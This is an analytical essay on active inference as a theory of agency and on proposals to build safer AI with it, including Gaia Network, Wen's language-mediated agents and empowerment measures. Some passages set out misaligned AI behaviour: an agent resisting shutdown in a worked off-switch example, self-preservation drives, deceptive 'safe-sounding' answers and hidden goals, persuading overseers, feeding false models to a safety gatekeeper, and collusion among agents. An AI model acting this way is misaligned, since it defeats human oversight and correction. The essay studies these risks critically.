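Large language models are a better test of whether active inference helps with unfamiliar designs, because developers built them without using it. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) tries to apply active inference to these models. It compares a model's training, in which it learns to predict text, to perception. It treats the model's outputs as the active states of a Markov blanket, because people publish the text, carry out the plans in it or feed it into other software.

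Kulveit and colleagues call language models atypical active inference agents because the models mostly lacked a way to perceive the results of their actions and learn from them. They expected the loop between action and perception to close in three ways. Text written by one model could end up in the training data of the next, developers could train a model on its conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously while people used it. They predicted that a tighter loop would make models more agentic and more aware of their own situation. They compare a model without the loop to a person trying to find himself when he can see only the feeds of dozens of security cameras. He could look for someone with the right hair colour, but waving a hand and watching for the movement would be highly effective.

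Today's tool-using agents have closed part of this loop. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, so it perceives the effects of its actions during the task. Developers also use reinforcement learning on such tasks, so the results of a model's actions can change the model itself. After release, what happens generally doesn't change the model until a later round of training. Kulveit made a similar distinction when Filan pointed out that a chatbot already reads back every word it produces. Kulveit agreed that this sort of closes the loop while the model is running, but compared it to a short-term memory that isn't stored.

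The models have become more agentic as the loop has tightened, as Kulveit and colleagues predicted, but this is weak evidence for their explanation. They expected minimising prediction error to produce a drive to change the world, even if nobody tried to make the models more agentic. Developers did try hard to do this, and rewarded models for completing tasks, so a theorist who had never heard of active inference could have made the same forecast. Kulveit told Filan that his preference for active inference over reinforcement learning was perhaps partly aesthetic, though he also finds the first stage of training harder to describe in terms of reward, because it doesn't use any.

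It is also unclear what corresponds to prior preferences in a language model. An organism has fixed expectations about variables such as its body temperature, and Kulveit agreed with Filan that learning to predict text gives a model nothing equivalent. He suggested that later training does this to some extent, by fixing the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubted that these beliefs are very firmly fixed, since people can undo the safety training of a very large model for less than 100 dollars.

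### Beliefs and goals that conflict

Leventov's own main objection is that an active inference agent has a single generative model, so all its beliefs must fit into one probability distribution. He thinks most real agents can't manage this, and calls the problem intrinsic contextuality. When a commenter asked what this meant, he described it as cognitive dissonance.

Suppose a woman is wondering which of three friends will come to dinner. When she thinks about Ann and Ben, who have quarrelled, she is sure that exactly one of them will come. She thinks the same about Ben and Cara, and about Ann and Cara. Each belief makes sense on its own, but they can't all be true, because at least two of the three friends must either both come or both stay away. No probability distribution over who comes agrees with all three beliefs, so predicting what she will say requires knowing which pair she is thinking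 about.

Leventov traces the problem to limited memory, time and energy, and suggests that the final theory of decisions should use the mathematics of quantum theory, which can handle probabilities that depend on context. He writes that active inference in its current form is "doomed" as a general theory of agency, but only in the sense that Newtonian mechanics is. Engineers still use Newton's laws where they are accurate enough, and active inference could similarly describe agents whose beliefs are nearly coherent. Kulveit is more hopeful. In his interview with Filan, he compares the theory to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were still unsure which formulations were equivalent, although he wonders whether Friston's ambition to explain everything with free energy goes too far.

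The objection is stronger against active inference as a description of agents than as an ideal for them. The woman with three friends has made a mistake and would do better to notice it and revise her beliefs. Leventov had wanted the theory to be normative as well as physical, and real agents can fall short of an ideal without refuting it. But if agents with limited resources could never make all their beliefs cohere, the ideal would not help them decide which inconsistencies to fix first.

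Active inference has no account of strategic interaction between an agent's goals, according to a 2025 critic who ranked it and expected utility maximisation as the two best candidate theories of agency. For example, a person may want both to finish a report and to get a good night's sleep. Active inference puts both wishes into one distribution of preferences but doesn't explain where their weights come from. If different parts of the person pursued different goals, each part might gain by exaggerating how much its own goal mattered.

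*Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) shows that active inference can accommodate strategy between separate agents. In the paper, agents play repeated games, and each has explicit beliefs about the internal states of the others. The group doesn't necessarily minimise expected free energy, even though each member chooses actions to minimise its own. This doesn't settle how goals interact within one agent, but if an agent's parts are like players in a game, the whole may not minimise expected free energy even if its parts do. The finding also complicates one advantage Leventov claimed for active inference over reinforcement learning, that active inference agents compose into larger ones at many scales.

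By December 2023, Leventov no longer thought that any framework for agency was foundational. He wanted people to judge them all as engineers would, by how well they help with tasks such as controlling and interpreting AI systems and getting agents to cooperate. He suspected that active inference was too restrictive for modelling cooperation between small numbers of people or governments, whose beliefs are often incoherent, and wondered whether LeCun's design would be a good middle ground. This weakens the contrast he had drawn a year earlier, since engineers would now choose a theory of agency much as they choose an architecture, by how useful it is.

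## Proposals to build safer AI on active inference

By the practical standard Leventov adopted at the end of 2023, active inference deserves a place in AI safety if it helps people control or understand AI systems. Some researchers had already argued that it would, because people could in principle inspect the model and goals an active inference agent uses to plan. Leventov was sympathetic, but in December 2023 he judged the papers making this argument "at best incomplete". By then he had made several proposals of his own, and other researchers have made more since.

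### People as the AI's only contact with the world

Leventov's earliest proposal, from July 2022, was to put humans in an AI's Markov blanket. With no cameras, robot arms or internet connection, the AI could learn about the world and affect it only through conversations with people. He compared this to an oracle AI, which only answers questions, and admitted that he hadn't reviewed earlier work on oracles. The Markov blanket comes from the general theory, but engineers could apply the proposal to any architecture. Leventov did not say what the AI should prefer or build a system to test the idea.

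The blanket would limit the AI's channels to the world but not what passes through them, so the AI could still act through a person who runs a program it wrote. The AI would also have a reason to influence what people report. If it prefers to hear that a factory is running safely, it could get that report by helping the manager make the factory safe or by persuading him that it already is. Defining the preference over the factory's actual state would help, as long as the AI's model distinguishes a safe factory from one whose manager has merely been persuaded that it is safe.

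Developers have mostly done the opposite. A chatbot without tools comes close to Leventov's design, since people wrote most of what it learned from and decide what to do with its answers. But companies now let their models browse the web and run code, because this makes the models much more useful.

### Sharing a model of the world

In *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (2023), Leventov argued that people and AIs should align their generative models before their goals. An active inference agent takes the first step of its best plan and then plans again, so he regarded its intermediate goals as predictions that it may drop at any time. He divided the generative model into methodology (how to reason, including about ethics), science (how the world works) and facts (its current state). He considered methodology the most important, because agents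 that reason alike can come to agree on the rest. He expected people and AIs that agreed on all three to arrive at the same plans.

This relies on active inference only as a theory of agency, since the AI could have any design. Leventov's example is an AI asked to make people happy. Its actions will depend on what it thinks happiness is, how it recognises happiness, and whether it minds making some people unhappy along the way. But agreement about the world isn't enough to align goals, since a doctor and a poisoner can agree on all of pharmacology. Leventov avoids this problem by counting ethics as part of methodology, so much of the difficulty of aligning goals becomes part of the difficulty of aligning methodology. He offers no procedure for solving it, and says that researchers first need a theory of agents that unites epistemology, logic and ethics.

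A commenter pointed out that two copies of an agent would have to compete if they were given only enough resources for one. Leventov accepted this as a valid caveat. Two identical delivery robots sharing one charger could agree on every fact, including that one will run out of power, and each could still prefer that it be the other one. Their designers could instead make both robots prefer that the parcels arrive, whichever robot carries them. People's preferences are harder to change this way because so many are about themselves and their families.

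The shared-model approach had appeared a few months earlier in a white paper by Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*. They imagine people and AIs cooperating because they share parts of one generative model and draw common goals from shared narratives. They treat active inference as a physical account of agency and, on that basis, recommend it as a way of building AI. They define intelligence as a system's capacity to generate evidence for its own existence, which is an awkward ideal for a machine that people may need to switch off. The paper is a roadmap, and *Toward Design of Synthetic Active Inference Agents by Mere Mortals* (2023) conceded that the technology for such ecosystems was "currently not yet available".

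*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) is more definite about where an AI's preferences should come from. It proposes an agent that would learn which hidden variables exist in its world and how they affect one another, including variables that describe other agents' models. An active inference agent's preferences are part of its model, so an AI that learned a person's model would also learn what she wants and could then act to fulfil her preferences. As an illustration, the paper sketches a mathematical version of Asimov's Laws of Robotics for an agent that acts cautiously to minimise the ill-being of others. This part of the work is conceptual.

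The hard step is working out someone's preferences from her behaviour. If a woman carries an umbrella on a dry day, she may expect rain or she may just like carrying it. A helpful AI needs to know which, because it should show her the forecast in the first case and leave her alone in the second. Even a long record of her behaviour will fit several combinations of beliefs and preferences unless the AI makes assumptions about how she reasons. Treating beliefs and preferences as parts of one model still requires those assumptions.

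### The Gaia Network

Leventov's most ambitious proposal, made with Rafael Kaufmann, is a worldwide network of models. *Gaia Network* (2023) presents it as a practical route to the Open Agency Architecture, a plan by the researcher known as Davidad. His plan is to have AI help build a detailed simulation of the world, then verify in it that an AI's actions avoid catastrophe. Gaia would resemble the Web, with probabilistic models in place of pages. Each model would describe one thing, such as a farm, and its owner could keep the underlying data private.

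*Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* (2024) follows a plant geneticist testing a new strain of maize. Her model needs an estimate of how rainfall affects yields, so it imports one that the network has pooled from other studies. She updates the model with her own results and publishes the new estimate, which changes the pooled figure for everyone else. The network credits her according to how much her work reduces free energy in other models. Farmers and companies could query the network before making decisions. The network could also check an AI's proposed action by estimating the probability of harm, taking into account the preferences and safety limits that users had supplied. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had proposed using a single "AI scientist" for this kind of check.

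Gaia uses active inference both as a general theory of agency and as an AI architecture. In line with the general theory, it uses free energy as a common currency for people, companies and AIs, but it is also a particular network design. Its models don't all have to be active inference agents, as long as they support approximate Bayesian inference.

Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, built a prototype called Fangorn in the first half of 2023. Each node modelled a piece of land, predicted its condition and could recommend ways to improve it. The company worked with a conservation organisation that manages projects in Colombia, and used GPT-4 to help turn expert knowledge into models. Users of the pilot reportedly kept asking for a finished product. The prototype left out the free energy economy and the "trust models" for judging which contributions were reliable. The company thought a small,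 controlled pilot could do without them, which is reasonable for farming. A safety gatekeeper would need them, because a hostile AI might contribute false models that made its own plans look harmless.

Leventov and Kaufmann argue that the network would resist this. It would never delete old contributions, so users could later give bad ones less weight. That helps only if someone notices the deception before acting on it. The trust models would also be on the network, so an attacker could try to corrupt them too. Leventov and Kaufmann list collusion among AI agents as an open problem, and admit that competition to build better Gaia agents could push people towards building artificial general intelligence.

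Agustín Covarrubias, commenting on the primer, was "deeply skeptical" that businesses and scientists would adopt such a complicated system, and asked why AI companies would want to. Leventov agreed that overall success was unlikely, and said AI would have to do most of the work. AI can now write much more of the software, but, as Leventov had acknowledged, a network is still of little use to its first members.

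### Beliefs and preferences in plain language

The safety case for active inference depends heavily on people being able to read an agent's beliefs and preferences. In a standard small model, these are tables of numbers. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) says that in complex environments such tables are no easier to understand than the weights of a neural network. The size of the tables supports this view. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million possible combinations, so a full table of how each combination might turn into every other has about a trillion entries for every action. Engineers can shrink the table by specifying which variables affect which. But if the agent learns its own variables, as Da Costa and colleagues want, those variables have no names to tell people what they represent.

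Wen's solution is to write the model in English and have a language model reason with it. One sentence might state what the agent expects to observe, another what an action will do, and another what it prefers. The agent then works in a loop:

1. It receives an observation and assesses how well its beliefs explain it. The language model does this twice, following two equivalent formulas for variational free energy, and repeats the analysis until the two verdicts agree.
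2. It proposes several plans and ranks them by expected free energy, again by reasoning in words from two versions of the formula.
3. It carries out the best plan itself or delegates it to other agents.
4. It reports prediction errors to the agent above it, which can revise the instructions.

Preferences pass down this hierarchy from human values at the top. The design is meant to contain errors, because a lower agent's mistake can spread only if a higher agent approves it. It uses active inference as an architecture, although the language model approximates the mathematics in words.

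A sentence is easier to read than a table, but it may not be what determines the agent's choice. The language model that interprets the sentence is also a large neural network. Wen warns that models trained to follow written principles may learn to produce "safe-sounding" answers that don't reflect their behaviour, and his own agents could do the same. The double check is also weaker than it looks, because one model writes both analyses and keeps going until they match. Agreement shows only that the model can be consistent, and a model with a hidden goal could be consistent too.

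Wen concedes that natural language might not make the system transparent and that his work "remains conceptual". He also expects his agents to develop instrumental convergence, including resource management and self-preservation. He hopes to contain this by requiring them to state any such goals as extensions of their core preferences, which again relies on the statements being accurate. He proposes testing how agents respond to human feedback mid-task and how far their preferences drift from the original constraints, which would be more informative than another argument for the design.

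### Preferences instead of rewards

De Vries makes an engineering case for active inference in robots. A typical robot has separate modules for perception, planning and control, and a failure in one can spread to the others. He would replace them with a single network of small units that pass probabilistic messages to their neighbours and update when a message changes. A robot footballer with a fraction of a second to decide whether to shoot can stop computing at any point and act on its current beliefs. If a camera fails, the rest of the network keeps working. These properties could prevent accidents, but they wouldn't stop a robot from competently pursuing the wrong goal.

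De Vries argues that reinforcement learning requires somebody to design a reward function, which is notoriously hard to do for every situation a robot might meet. A standard agent also has no principled way to check whether its reward is correct, because the reward lies outside its beliefs. In active inference the preferences are part of the model, so the agent can learn them from experience. But de Vries acknowledges that his discussion assumes a practitioner specifies them. He hopes that designers will eventually need to state only high-level aims, such as the condition in which a cleaning robot should leave a room.

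Even that can go wrong in a way that a reward would not. Suppose the room contains a vase, and the designer, without thinking about it, sets the preferred distribution for it to 50% intact and 50% broken. The robot can take a careful route that always spares the vase or a careless one that breaks it half the time, and both leave the floor equally clean. The careful route has a risk of ln(1/0.5), about 0.69 nats. The careless route has a risk of zero because its outcomes match the preferred distribution exactly, so the robot favours it. To express indifference, the designer has to leave the vase out of the preferences, and then the robot has no reason to protect it, just as if she had left it out of a reward function.

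Learning preferences from people could avoid some of these mistakes. The defender of the free energy principle who commented on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* also suggested recording how often people take each action and get each outcome in some area of work, then training an agent to reproduce that distribution. Designers could then shift the outcomes slightly towards better ones while keeping the frequency of each action the same. An agent that always took some drastic action would have a risk of at least ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, if people take that action once in a thousand decisions, and an infinite risk if people never take it.

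This safeguard is attractive, but it applies equally to good ideas, since a new medicine is as absent from the records as a new weapon. Byrnes made this objection in his reply, saying that innovation means leaving the distribution of past behaviour. He added that many human actions, such as deciding what to think about, can't be observed, and that even visible ones can be hard to tell from accidents. The method seems better suited to routine work, where people already know roughly what good behaviour looks like, than to the work of an AI scientist.

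### Does curiosity make an agent defer to people?

Wen also claims that the drive to minimise surprise makes an agent more responsive to correction. The off-switch example shows why this doesn't follow. The agent that preferred to keep running favoured resisting shutdown by 1.76 nats. Suppose that people will explain their reasons only if it cooperates, and that the explanation would settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers the agent considers equally likely. Resisting then adds 0.69 nats of ambiguity because it leaves the agent with an uninformative observation, but the agent still favours resisting by about 1.07 nats.

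An agent has a better reason to consult people if it prefers to give them what they want but is unsure what that is. But it may find out by reading their email instead of asking. It also has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident, even if it is wrong. For an agent to accept correction reliably, its designers would have to build that into its preferences or keep the off switch out of its reach.

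### Measuring agency in AI systems

The clearest safety use of active inference as a general theory is to measure agency in AI systems, including those not built on active inference. *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (Wilson, Albarracin et al., 2026) proposes this use and borrows its method from psychiatry, where researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's behaviour and look for the parameters that explain it. A model fitted to an AI's behaviour would describe the AI's beliefs and preferences, and regulators could use that description to choose suitable controls.

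Their measure is empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next. In simple cases, this is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reliably choose between. They demonstrate it in a version of the earlier T-shaped maze where the cue reveals which arm holds cheese and which gives an electric shock. At the start the agent has three actions, but going left and going right lead to the same even gamble, so only two options are distinguishable and empowerment is 1 bit. After the agent visits the cue, all three actions have different, predictable results, and empowerment rises to about 1.585 bits. If it enters an arm first, it is stuck there and empowerment falls to zero.

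Wilson and colleagues call these intermediate, high and low agency. They conclude that people can control low-agency systems with physical limits, but must influence highly agentic ones by shaping their preferences. The maze gives little support for this conclusion. The three figures describe the same agent in different places, so they reflect its situation more than its character. The trap is also a physical limit, and it works perfectly whatever the agent prefers.

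The measure also depends on what counts as an observation. Wilson and colleagues note that in a standard software version of the maze, which has 24 distinct observations, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. For a language model agent with access to a computer, researchers would have to decide which of countless possible observations matter. They would also have to estimate the agent's predictions about the effects of its actions, which they could read off directly in the maze. Wilson and colleagues have not yet tried the method on an existing AI system. If they can solve these problems, it could be useful to know that a new model has far more influence over its surroundings than the last one, though regulators would still need to find out its goals.

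The maze also complicates the idea that curiosity is a safety feature, because the agent gains control by gaining information, without any explicit goal of becoming more powerful.

### What working systems have shown

In the same discussion of his post, Byrnes doubted that anyone could ever program an artificial general intelligence in the style of active inference. He expected that understanding the world better than humans do would require the trial and error of reinforcement learning.

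The best evidence against Byrnes is AXIOM, an active inference system that models its surroundings as objects. Da Costa and colleagues report that it mastered arcade games within 10,000 interaction steps, or about 17 minutes of play at ten steps a second, with much less experience and computation than deep reinforcement learning needs. AXIOM shows that an active inference agent can learn quickly when its world consists of a few moving objects. But Byrnes was talking about systems that can do original science and design factories, and the most capable agents today are language models trained partly with reinforcement learning. De Vries, who is much more optimistic than Byrnes, describes the engineering case for active inference as "largely unvalidated" outside small experiments.

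AXIOM's speed is also weak evidence of safety. Commenting in 2023 on a planning method by Friston and several collaborators, Leventov pointed out that fast, efficient planning is a capability rather than a safety characteristic. The later proposals give more detail about where preferences might come from and how people might inspect them, but none includes a test of whether an active inference agent accepts correction more readily than a comparable reinforcement learning agent. His judgement that the safety case was incomplete therefore still stands. Researchers could begin testing this by giving a small system like AXIOM and a reinforcement learning agent the same game and an off switch that either could learn to block.
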